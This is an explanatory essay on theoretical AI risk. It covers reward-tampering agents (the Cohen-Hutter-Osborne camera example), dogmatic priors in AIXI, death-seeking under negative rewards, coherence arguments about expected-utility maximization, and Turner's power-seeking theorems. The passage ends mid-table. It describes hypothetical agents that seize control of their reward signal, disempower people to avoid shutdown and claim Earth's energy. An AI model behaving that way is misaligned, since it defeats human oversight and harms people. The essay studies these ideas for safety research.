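*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) extends this into an argument about catastrophe. The agent in the paper learns its goal from the rewards it gets. If people send a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that its goal is for the reward to be sent, and no observation can refute that.

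Their main example is a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen fits two hypotheses. One is that the reward matches the number on the box, and the other is that it matches the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number on it in front of the camera. The reward matches the paper, so the agent drops the first hypothesis. Its best plan is now to control what the camera sees and make sure nobody ever interferes. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter add that more energy can always make the camera a little safer from asteroids, cosmic rays and people. The agent would want all the usable energy on Earth, including what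 we need to grow food.

Cohen goes through each assumption behind this in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

| Assumption | Is it Bayesian? |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent thinks up hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do | No, this is a capability, and the hypotheses need not carry probabilities |
| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | Yes, this is expected utility applied to experiments |
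| 3. Its prior doesn't strongly favour the hypothesis its designers intended | Yes as stated, though any learner has some bias that plays the part of a prior |
| 4. Experiments are cheap | No, this depends on the environment and on how far ahead the agent looks |
| 5. Some available course of action would let it take over | No |
| 6. A much more advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one if winning is possible | No |

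AIXI's prior shows how the second, third and fourth assumptions interact. Suppose the camera hypothesis takes 10 more bits to write down than the box hypothesis, so that the odds against it are 1,024 to 1. The box has been giving a reward of 0.6 a step, controlling the camera would give 1, and running the test means giving up one step's usual reward. If taking control has no other downside, the test is worth running for an agent that expects to live for more than about 1,536 further steps. Each extra bit roughly doubles that figure. In Cohen's own example of a test that isn't worth running, the odds are a billion to one, or about 30 bits, and only five rewards are left to collect.

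Cohen acknowledges that the argument has exceptions. The third assumption fails for a chess program, because the hypothesis that reward comes from winning is far simpler than one that includes a planet and a computer. The fourth can fail for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards. Cohen has also designed an agent that violates the second. But he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it, whether engineers build in the planning it requires or a search through many policies happens to find it.

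Most of the argument would still hold if the agent were not Bayesian. An agent can make two guesses, test them and stick with the one that worked without using probabilities.

The demand for unlimited energy, by contrast, requires something close to an expected-reward maximizer. Cohen's agent would work to cut the risk of losing any of its reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million, much as Bostrom's agent keeps recounting its 32 paperclips. An agent that stopped once its reward looked secure would take less energy, but it might still disempower people to secure that reward, since they would shut it down if they caught it tampering.

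AIXI wants reward by definition. Whether systems trained with rewards come to want them is a separate question.

### A bad prior makes a bad agent

AIXI's prior depends on the programming language $U$. In another language, the 3-bit program from the earlier example might take 5 bits and the 5-bit program might take 3. AIXI would then choose Y first, because its expected reward would be 2.4, compared with 0.2 for X. For pure prediction, the choice of language hardly matters in the long run, because it changes the number of errors only by a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that an agent that has to act has no such guarantee.

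Their main construction is the dogmatic prior. Take any policy that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing. Now give most of the prior weight to a world that looks normal while the agent follows the policy and pays 0 for ever once it deviates, which Leike and Hutter call hell. Following the policy never produces evidence against hell, because a normal world would look exactly the same. The agent's probability for hell stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that whoever builds the prior can choose. Deviating is then worth at most

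$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} < \varepsilon,$$

so AIXI keeps to the policy for as long as it expects the policy to earn more than $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, an expected reward of 0.02 is enough to keep it there, even if another policy would really earn 0.9.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than tossing a coin, even though this AIXI is as fully Bayesian as any other. The corollary "Some AIXIs are Stupid" proves that an AIXI with the wrong prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. Another corollary implies that under a suitable prior, doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy. A fully Bayesian agent can therefore be inert, or can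 keep following a harmful policy that it would drop if it ever tried anything else.

Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a prior that stops AIXItl from taking any action. AIXItl is a computable version of AIXI with limits on time and program length.

Nobody would choose these priors on purpose, and Leike and Hutter call the languages behind them unnatural. But they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural language, and the one serious attempt they discuss failed. A Bayesian agent explores only as much as its prior makes worthwhile, so a bias in the prior can last forever. Extra exploration helps, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling as a way to get it. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts as if it were true. But exploring more can also be dangerous. One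 agent that Leike and Hutter discuss is guaranteed to perform well on average eventually, but to do so it must try actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

### The sign of the rewards

Some of the programs in AIXI's prior eventually stop producing output, and no algorithm can filter them all out, so AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, since an agent that gets no percept can't act again. They prove that a reward maximizer treats death in this sense exactly like a state where the reward is always 0.

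Death gives the agent a reward of 0, which is the worst possible result if rewards run from 0 to 1 and the best if they run from −1 to 0. If staying alive gives 0.3 per step, the agent avoids death. If 1 is then subtracted from every reward, staying alive gives −0.7 but death still gives 0, so the agent will choose an action that is certain to kill it. In standard reinforcement learning, subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Here it makes a self-preserving agent seek death, even though its beliefs and reasoning haven't changed.

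So whether this agent shows the self-preservation that Omohundro expected from almost any goal depends on where the designer sets the zero point of the reward scale. Martin and colleagues suggest using this as a tripwire, in which an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself further. They admit that such an agent would also be a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself is a hard design problem.

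Those two theorems are about a variant of AIXI that knows its environment from the start. AIXI itself has to estimate the danger, and it gets this wrong because it can observe its survival but never its own death. Each step it survives is evidence for a safe world over a risky one. Suppose one hypothesis gives a 10% chance of death per step and another is the same except that it is safe. After 20 steps, the odds of the risky hypothesis against the safe one have fallen to about 12% of what they were. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk on the path it actually takes goes to zero, even if the real risk doesn't. It may go on believing that other actions, such as stepping off a cliff, would kill it, because it gets no evidence about them if it never takes them.

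The Bayesian delivery robot that disabled its switch every morning had the correct probability that the technician would come on a given day, one in a hundred. If being switched off were permanent, an AIXI agent in its place would treat each morning without a technician as evidence that none was coming, and might eventually stop disabling the switch.

### AIXI with other goals

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace AIXI's reward with a utility function over the whole history of actions and percepts, partly for safety. They think AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards it was given, so they want a version whose goals a designer can set.

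The utility function has to be continuous, meaning that events in the very distant future can change total utility only slightly. Without that condition, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, pressing it at step $t$ gives a reward of $1 - 1/t$, and there is no penalty for waiting. Never pressing the button gives no reward, but whichever step the agent chooses, pressing one step later would give a larger one.

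Any continuous utility function can be combined with the same prior and updating rule, so Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is nearly true by definition in this model. The change doesn't by itself prevent tampering, because the history records what the agent perceived rather than the actual state of the world. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent had a utility function over its observations and still used the delusion box.

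Wyeth and Hutter also question whether the missing probability should be treated as the chance of death. When a program stops producing output, AIXI may have no prediction from it. On that reading, AIXI has a set of probability distributions, one for each way of assigning the missing probability. They study an agent that values each policy by its expected utility under the least favourable distribution in the set, a quantity known as a Choquet integral. This resembles the worst-case planning that Gilboa and colleagues defended.

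Their example has two actions. The first pays 1 and is safe. The second pays 2, but half the time no percept comes back and the interaction ends. Rewards at step $t$ count for $2^{-t}$, so always taking the first action is worth 1. If silence means death, always taking the second is worth

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t} = \tfrac{2}{3},$$

and the agent plays safe. If silence means ignorance, the worst that can follow it is the lowest reward this environment ever gives, which is 1 a step. The second policy is then worth 4/3, and the agent prefers it. A rule that always assumes the worst has produced the bolder agent, because its worst case doesn't include dying. The two readings give the same values when 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative.

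An agent that uses the worst-case rule isn't strictly Bayesian, since no single probability distribution describes its beliefs. It can still pursue any continuous utility function, including harmful ones. Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and say ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism.

### What an incomputable agent can forecast

No real system will be AIXI. Martin and colleagues warn that computable agents may behave differently from the ideal ones in their theorems. AIXI is also separate from the world it models. All its hypotheses are computable and AIXI isn't, so none of them contains an exact copy of it. A real system runs on hardware that people can unplug or alter. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an earlier paper by the same two authors who generalized AIXI's goals, tries to prove where AIXI fails as a model of an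 agent inside its environment.

Ring and Orseau argue that incomputable agents are worth studying because only they are guaranteed to find the best strategy, which helps in reasoning about the limits of computable ones. AIXI is therefore a better guide to which problems extra computing power won't fix than to how any particular system will behave. If an agent with unlimited computing power would still rather control its reward than do what the reward was meant to encourage, more computing power won't fix that problem in a weaker system with the same aim. But a weaker system might never think of controlling its reward, might have learned with different biases, or might not seek reward at all.

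Several of the results depend very little on the features that make AIXI impossible to build. The camera argument needs only two hypotheses and a piece of paper. Dogmatic priors can trap Bayesian reinforcement learners in general, with some exceptions. A computable agent that receives negative rewards would also seek death if its designers assigned a reward of 0 to everything after death.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, show that an agent can have a near-ideal performance guarantee without one large part of AIXI, its beliefs about the world. Their agent, AIQI, predicts how much reward will follow each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but sometimes acts at random. It doesn't simulate its environment or plan ahead. They prove that AIQI eventually gets, and stays, as close as you like to the best achievable reward, provided that the true pattern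 of its rewards is among its hypotheses. AIXI can't match this, because doing so requires sometimes acting at random. AIQI is still partly Bayesian, since it uses Bayes' rule to weigh its hypotheses about reward. The guarantee is relative to the best AIQI could still do from its current situation, so an agent that had already ruined most of its prospects could also satisfy it.

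## Whether avoiding exploitation forces an agent to maximize expected utility

AIXI maximizes expected reward because Hutter defined it that way. Nobody writes such a definition into a trained neural network, so anyone who expects advanced AI to be a maximizer needs a reason to think that competence will make it one. The usual reason is that an agent with conflicting preferences can make a series of trades that leaves it worse off, even without bad luck, and a capable agent presumably wouldn't do this. The full argument, from avoiding such losses to being dangerous, has four steps.

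1. An agent that doesn't act as an expected-utility maximizer will accept some series of choices that is sure to leave it worse off.
2. Capable AI systems won't accept such choices.
3. So capable AI systems will act as expected-utility maximizers.
4. Systems that act as expected-utility maximizers pursue results in the world, which gives them reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown.

People in AI safety call this a coherence argument. Omohundro gave an early version, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a longer one in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Yudkowsky argues that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will follow a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

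### Trading in a circle

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 for any trade it likes. It starts with A and pays $1 to swap A for C, because it prefers C to A. It then pays $1 to swap C for B, and another $1 to swap B for A. These trades, which economists call a money pump, leave it with A again and $3 less than it started with.

No utility function fits these preferences, since it would need $u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A)$. Any consistent ranking of the three options would stop the loss, and there are six such rankings even without ties. The argument therefore restricts how an agent's preferences fit together without determining what the agent wants. It also assumes that the agent consistently prefers having more money, or more of something else that the trades use up, such as time.

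Yudkowsky extends the idea to quantities with a hospital administrator who has a fixed budget and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. Suppose he spends $1,000,000 on a transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three. Reversing both decisions would save two more lives and free up $900,000. If no such improvement is available, then his choices must fit a single price per life, leaving aside options too large for the remaining budget. He is then an as-if maximizer and doesn't have to think of a price. If he accepts everything below $500,000 a life, rejects everything above $600,000, and sees nothing in between, then $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well.

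### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

With uncertain outcomes, an agent has to rank gambles as well as things. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern identified four axioms that such a ranking must satisfy to fit expected utility. For all gambles $X$, $Y$ and $Z$:

- *Completeness:* the agent likes $X$ at least as much as $Y$, or $Y$ at least as much as $X$, or both.
- *Transitivity:* if it likes $X$ at least as much as $Y$, and $Y$ at least as much as $Z$, then it likes $X$ at least as much as $Z$.
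- *Independence:* if it prefers $X$ to $Y$, it also prefers $pX + (1-p)Z$ to $pY + (1-p)Z$, for every probability $p$ strictly between 0 and 1.
- *Continuity:* if it prefers $X$ to $Y$ and $Y$ to $Z$, then some mixture of $X$ and $Z$ is better than $Y$, and some other mixture of them is worse.

Here $pX + (1-p)Z$ means a chance $p$ of getting $X$ and otherwise $Z$. The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that

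$$X \succeq Y \iff \sum_o P_X(o)\,u(o) \;\ge\; \sum_o P_Y(o)\,u(o),$$

where $\succeq$ means "liked at least as much as" and $P_X(o)$ is the probability that gamble $X$ gives outcome $o$.

The theorem says nothing about losses, so an argument about competence also has to show that an agent loses something by breaking an axiom. The circular trades show this for one kind of intransitive preference. For independence, Yudkowsky adapts a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has zero utility, the first preference requires $u(1\text{M}) > 0.9\,u(5\text{M})$ and the second requires $0.45\,u(5\text{M}) > 0.5\,u(1\text{M})$, which is the reverse of the first inequality divided by two.

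An exploiter can make someone with these preferences lose money by showing them a switch set to "certain million" and telling them that they will play only if a coin lands tails. Before the toss, they have a 50% chance of $1 million, and they will pay a penny to move the switch to the other gamble, which gives them a 45% chance of $5 million. If the coin lands tails, they face the first choice again and pay another penny to move the switch back, so they have spent two pennies to leave the switch where it was. If it lands heads, they win nothing and have lost the first penny.

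An agent can avoid this exploitation in two ways without maximizing expected utility. It can foresee the second payment and refuse to make the first. Or it can choose a whole plan at the start and stick to it, moving the switch once and then leaving it alone. Sticking to the plan means turning down a trade after the toss that the agent would accept if it were choosing afresh. Philosophers disagree about whether that is rational. But a prediction about AI depends on whether anyone will build or train a system that sticks to its plans, and they may well do so either way.

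### What Dutch books add

The theorem takes probabilities as given, so it takes a separate argument to show that an agent's beliefs should obey the rules of probability. That argument uses Dutch books, which are sets of bets that together guarantee a loss. In Yudkowsky's example, an agent gives a coin a 0.6 chance of heads and a 0.7 chance of tails. It is offered 0.8 of an apple if the coin lands heads and 0.8 of an apple if it lands tails, in exchange for one whole apple. The agent values the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so it accepts and loses a fifth of an apple. An agent whose probabilities add up to only 0.9 makes the opposite mistake. It refuses to trade one apple for a guaranteed 1.1 apples, because it values them at 0.99.

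*Revealed Rationality* (2026), which applies these results to AI models, states Bruno de Finetti's general theorem that an agent's probabilities are safe from Dutch books exactly when they obey the rules of probability.

A similar trick works on agents that don't update by Bayes' rule. One of the delivery robots kept its 0.5 probability that the door was locked whatever the sensor read. Suppose that before the reading it accepts that the probability is 0.2 given an "open" reading and 0.8 given a "locked" one, but it still goes back to 0.5 when the reading comes. A bookmaker who knows this pays the robot 0.2 for a ticket that pays 1 if the door is locked, with a refund unless the sensor reads "open". The bookmaker also sells the robot a second such ticket for 0.8, with a refund unless the sensor reads "locked". After an "open" reading, the bookmaker sells the first ticket back for 0.5. After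 a "locked" reading, the bookmaker buys the second one back for 0.5. The robot loses 0.3 after either reading, whether or not the door is locked.

Dutch book arguments therefore support two of the three parts of Bayesian rationality, holding probabilities and updating them, but they put no limits on which outcomes an agent prefers. Avoiding Dutch books doesn't make an agent's beliefs accurate either. The robot that started out certain the door was open is safe from Dutch books but still walks into locked doors. *Revealed Rationality* likewise says of a model's well-defined probability measure and utility function that "both could be terrible."

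### Preferences with gaps

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley reviewed the results that writers on AI cite for the first step of the argument. None of them shows that an agent is liable to follow a dominated strategy if it doesn't act as an expected-utility maximizer.

| Result | What it establishes | What the argument still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences fit expected utility if and only if they obey the four axioms | A link to losses |
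| Savage's theorem | Much the same, but with probabilities derived from preferences | A link to losses |
| Dutch books | Incoherent beliefs expose an agent to sure losses | Any restriction on preferences among outcomes |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that obey certain axioms behave like probabilities | A link to losses, and any restriction on preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy escapes domination if and only if it maximizes expected utility under some prior that rules nothing out | A reason to expect complete and transitive preferences, which it assumes |

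The last row matters most because Yudkowsky calls the complete class theorem the real argument, though he admits he can't reduce it to a simple demonstration. He describes his own examples as intuitive arguments that such a theorem ought to exist, rather than proofs of one.

Thornley mainly argues against completeness, the axiom that an agent must either prefer one of two options or be indifferent between them. An agent can lack a preference in two ways. If it is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to either pot makes it prefer that pot. But an agent with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none after a dollar is added to one of them. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap. Completeness can look trivial because an agent offered two things has to do something, but an agent can choose one option even when it has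 a preferential gap between them.

Let A be the egg, A+ the egg plus a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A+ to A but has a preferential gap between B and each of them. No utility function can represent these preferences. Treating each gap as a tie would require $u(A+) = u(B) = u(A)$, but the agent's preference for A+ over A requires $u(A+) > u(A)$.

If this agent has A+ and someone offers it B in exchange, it may accept, since it doesn't prefer A+ to B. If someone then offers it A for B, it may accept again, which leaves it with the egg but not the dollar when it could have kept both. Unlike the agent with circular preferences, though, it doesn't prefer what it is offered to what it has in either trade.

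The agent is certain to avoid the loss if it never chooses an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. After turning down A+, it refuses A and keeps the album. It doesn't consider the album worse than A+, so it has lost nothing.

The rule never makes the agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it knows which trades are coming and plans for them. Suppose the rule forbids $X$ because $X$ is worse than A+, and the agent is left with $Y$, which is worse than $X$. By transitivity, $Y$ is also worse than A+, so the rule would forbid $Y$ too. The rule could then cause trouble only if every option were worse than A+, and an agent that plans ahead wouldn't have given up A+ to get there.

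The rule does require the agent to remember what it has turned down. An agent without that memory could still make both trades.

Thornley's objection implies that an agent can avoid sure losses without maximizing expected utility. It also weakens the case for the other axioms, because the most careful money-pump arguments for them, by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, assume completeness.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thinks Thornley overstates the case. He replied that every theorem has assumptions, and gave a short proof that an agent which puts a price on every swap can avoid money pumps only if it has no circular preferences. Thornley agreed that this was a theorem. But having no circular preferences is a much weaker condition than maximizing expected utility, and the proof assumes complete preferences, since any agent that puts a price on every swap has them.

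Most of the danger remains despite this objection, as it did when the delivery robot had circular preferences among parcels. A robot with gaps in its preferences may still prefer any delivery to none. Gaps reduce the danger only if they lie between the right options, which is why some designers want to put one between being shut down and staying on.

### Is incoherence worth fixing?

Even if every departure from maximizing expected utility exposed an agent to some possible loss, the argument would still depend on capable systems removing those departures. Yudkowsky defends this step in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. If an agent spends $150 on taxis around San Francisco Bay and ends up where it began, both the agent and its programmers can notice the waste without knowing any theorems. A training process that rewards good results will also tend to remove wasteful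 habits, even if no one notices them.

Yudkowsky claims that people won't be able to predict any large incoherence in a sufficiently optimized agent. If we could easily work out that the agent was about to waste resources, so could the agent. He doesn't claim that it will be perfectly coherent, which would take too much computation. For example, an agent might give a mathematical statement a low probability, then think of a useful lemma and give the statement and the lemma together a higher one. No coherent agent could do this, because two things can't be more likely to be true together than one of them alone.

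Yudkowsky lists several exceptions. Some incoherence may do the agent no harm and so not be worth fixing. There may be a better decision theory that nobody has found. And developers might get a powerful system by running a fixed algorithm on a huge amount of hardware while preventing it from improving itself, and such a system might never have faced strong pressure to be coherent. Elsewhere, he put at 75% the chance that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival will have faced strong, general optimization pressure.

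Bales argues in *Philosophical Studies* that capable systems will often benefit more from other improvements than from becoming coherent. He agrees with Bostrom that a potential loss hardly matters if nobody is likely to impose it. An adversary can also exploit an AI by lying to it, threatening it, or knowing more than it does about the stock market, and consistent preferences don't protect against any of these. Effort spent on making preferences consistent could instead go into understanding the stock market.

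Fixing an inconsistency can also make things worse by the agent's own standards. Suppose an AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A builds a successor that keeps the first two preferences but prefers A to C. The successor will pay to swap C for A, which the original AI considers a worse outcome because it prefers C.

Bales points to company boards as evidence that competition doesn't always remove incoherence. Let three directors rank three plans:

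- Alice: Z, X, Y
- Bob: X, Y, Z
- Carol: Y, Z, X

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a board that decides by majority vote. From best to worst, Alice ranks three options Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Each ranking is consistent, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Boards in competitive markets have long decided by majority vote, so either nobody exploits such cycles much or voting has advantages that outweigh the losses.

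The example counts against the idea that powerful agents must be coherent, but incoherent agents could still do harm. If X, Y and Z are three sites for a chemical plant, people living near whichever one the agent chooses could lose their water supply.

Bales also finds a gap in the argument's first step that doesn't depend on completeness. As far as he knows, nobody has found a set of trades that guarantees a loss for every agent that violates continuity. The closest example is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a risk of some terrible outcome, whether the risk is 10%, 1%, 0.1%, or smaller still. That looks unwise, but the agent does reduce its risk by paying. An AI that considered some outcome infinitely bad would behave this way.

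His conclusion is weaker than the third step. He thinks optimization will probably push advanced AI towards acting like an expected-utility maximizer, especially in situations that it meets often and where somebody might exploit it. Nobody knows how close it will get. Unlike Thornley, he suspects that a money-pump argument for completeness works if the aim is only to predict how an AI will behave, not to describe how it decides.

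### Any behaviour maximizes something

In his own objection, Shah grants the argument's first three steps and disputes the fourth. He builds on the point, which Armstrong and colleagues also made, that every behaviour fits some utility function.

The construction takes one line. Let $\pi$ be any policy at all, and let $h$ be the whole history of the world up to the moment when the system takes action $a$. Define

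$$U(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \pi \text{ takes action } a \text{ after history } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Following $\pi$ earns 1 at every step, and any departure from it earns less. So a robot that twitches on the floor forever maximizes a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches. It won't gather resources or guard its off switch, and nobody can exploit it.

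The same defense works for the agent in the money pump. Perhaps it wanted C at the first trade, B at the second and A at the third, and thought the sequence was well worth 3. In Katja Grace's example, an airline hasn't tricked a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home.

Defenders of the argument can answer that utility should depend on the state of the world at a given time, not on its whole history. Going in a circle is then a waste, and the axioms rule out some behaviour. Shah replies that the argument then depends on this restriction, which the theorem doesn't justify. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms apply to whatever we choose to call an outcome. If whole histories count as outcomes, then everything acts as a maximizer, not just capable AI. Anyone who counts only states of the world has to explain why an AI would care about those.

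He adds a thought experiment that I find hard to answer on the theorem's behalf: 

imagine a universe with no chance in it, and an AI that can predict it perfectly. If advanced AI is dangerous in our world, it should be dangerous there too. But without uncertainty, most of the axioms have nothing to apply to, and all that remains is that the AI ranks outcomes consistently. It would be very strange if a consistent ranking were enough to show that an AI will take over the world.

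So if Shah's objection is right, an agent can act like a maximizer without pursuing results in the world. He doesn't extend the objection to systems that calculate with an explicit utility function. A function simple enough to write down will usually describe a recognizable goal, and he expects most systems that maximize such a function to be goal-directed.

### Agents that already have goals

Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's reasoning but thinks it misses a connection between coherence and goals. One way to connect them is to read the coherence argument as the claim that if an agent has goals and pursues them well, it will look like an expected-utility maximizer. Yudkowsky's examples fit this reading, because his hospital administrator wants to save lives and his fruit trader wants more fruit before the argument begins.

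On this reading, Shah's twitching robot is not a counterexample, because it isn't trying to achieve anything. But we then need another reason to expect AI systems to have goals. Training may provide one, because if developers grade a system on the results of its actions, training will tend to remove policies that run in circles, along with any preference for running in circles. Shah accepts that there are plausible arguments of this kind. But they are about how people build AI, and someone convinced by them could worry about AI without relying on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

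Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, agrees that coherence is logically compatible with any behaviour, but thinks it can still make some behaviour more likely. A system isn't coherent just because an observer can invent a utility function for it, since coherence also depends on what happens inside the system.

Her example is an assistant bot that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less access than the original $5 membership gave. If the bot actually values gym access and the user's money, and weighs them differently from one decision to the next, it has a reason to change. Its makers also have a reason to change it, and a rival bot without the fault has an advantage. An observer could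 instead explain the purchases by supposing that the bot likes this sequence.

Grace expects such changes to make systems more goal-directed on average. A company that rotates between three chief executives with different plans wastes much of its effort undoing earlier work, and it will get further if it sticks to any one of the plans. She also thinks that a system that removes its inconsistencies will usually end up with preferences close to its original ones. If it used to trade a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to start pursuing some exact sequence of trades.

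This restores a probabilistic version of the step that Shah removed, but only for systems that already have something like preferences. How much it matters depends on how strong the pressure is, which nobody has measured. Grace notes that humans still make Allais's inconsistent choices after hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, lists four conditions for an agent to reform itself and acknowledges that the pressure may often be too weak to matter. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, face a large enough chance of loss to make fixing it a priority, respond to that loss by wanting to be coherent, and be able to change its own preferences.

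Developers could also apply the pressure on purpose. *Revealed Rationality* proposes adding the axioms to a model's training as a penalty for inconsistency, so that "whatever the model does, it should do coherently". The proposal relies on other training signals to determine what goals the model should have. If a model had picked up a harmful goal, the penalty could leave that goal in place and make the model pursue it more efficiently.

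## Power-seeking theorems, with and without expected-utility maximization

The coherence arguments leave open how close capable AI systems will come to maximizing expected utility. Another group of results assumes a way of making decisions and concerns how many goals would lead an agent that decides this way to stay switched on and keep its options open. The best-known of these theorems assume that agents maximize expected utility perfectly. Later work drops that assumption and finds much the same tendency, but its results are harder to use to predict what any particular system will do.

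### Optimal policies

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies agents in Markov decision processes with a finite set of states. Each state gives a reward, and each action leads to a new state with fixed probabilities. An optimal policy maximizes expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. The theorems rely on this maximization but not on Bayesian updating, because the agent knows all the probabilities from the start and has nothing to learn.

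Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure the power of a state by how much reward an agent could get from there on, averaged over many possible reward functions $R$:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the agent can expect to collect starting from state $s$, when each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by $\gamma$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for merely being in $s$, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

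Let every state's reward be a random number between 0 and 1. After shutdown, an agent stays in one state forever, so the power of shutdown is 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can reach two states, and stay in the one with the higher reward, gets the larger of two such numbers, which is 2/3 on average.

These figures depend on the mix of reward functions. If every function in the mix rewarded only shutdown, shutdown would be the most powerful state. Turner and colleagues therefore count permutations, the different ways of assigning the same rewards to states. If a reward function makes shutdown the best place to end up, swapping shutdown's reward with that of another state where the agent could settle produces a function that makes staying on better. Each permutation that favours shutdown can be paired with a different one that favours staying on, so at least as many permutations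 favour staying on as favour shutdown. For an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, more permutations generally favour staying on once there are two other states to settle in.

In Pac-Man, a player about to meet a deadly ghost can reach thousands of other endings by turning around. Most reward functions therefore favour turning around, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

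Turner and colleagues also describe an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. They conjecture, but do not prove, that patient agents would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense.

### Retargetable decision rules

Trained systems seldom act optimally. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replace the optimal policy with any decision rule that has an adjustable setting $\theta$. The setting might be a utility function, the reward function that developers use in training, or a number. Let $f(X\mid\theta)$ be the probability that the rule picks an outcome in the set $X$.

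The orbit of $\theta$ is the set of all settings we can get by permuting it. If $\theta$ assigns the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to three outcomes, its orbit contains the six ways of assigning those numbers to those outcomes.

Now compare two sets of outcomes, $A$ and $B$. A setting favours $A$ if it makes the rule more likely to pick from $A$ than from $B$. The rule is $n$-retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if, for every orbit, there are $n$ permutations that do the following to each setting in the orbit that favours $A$:

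1. Each permutation turns the setting into one that favours $B$.
2. The new setting is one that the rule allows.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same new setting, even from different starting points.

Theorem 3.6 in the paper is that, for any such rule and any $\theta$,

$$\big|\{\theta' \in \text{Orbit}(\theta) : f(B\mid\theta') > f(A\mid\theta')\}\big| \;\ge\; n\,\big|\{\theta' \in \text{Orbit}(\theta) : f(A\mid\theta') > f(B\mid\theta')\}\big|.$$

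In words, at least $n$ times as many settings favour $B$ as favour $A$. To prove this, suppose $k$ settings in the orbit favour $A$. Applying the $n$ permutations to each of them gives $nk$ allowed settings that favour $B$. These are all distinct, because the third condition prevents different permutations from producing the same setting, and a single permutation never sends two different settings to the same one. So at least $nk$ settings favour $B$. The proof doesn't require the agent to have beliefs or to maximize anything.

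Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with a simplified Pac-Man that has three endings: dying at once, eating a cherry and eating an apple. $A$ contains only death, and $B$ contains the two fruits. A maximizer dies only if death has the highest utility, 10, as it does in two of the six ways to assign the utilities to the endings. Swapping death's utility with the cherry's turns those two assignments into two in which Pac-Man survives, and swapping it with the apple's gives the other two. The maximizing rule is therefore 2-retargetable from death to fruit.

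The table gives Pac-Man's chance of survival under four rules. A satisficer picks at random among the outcomes that are good enough, here those with a utility of at least 3.

| Utility of death, cherry, apple | Maximizer | Minimizer | Random choice | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
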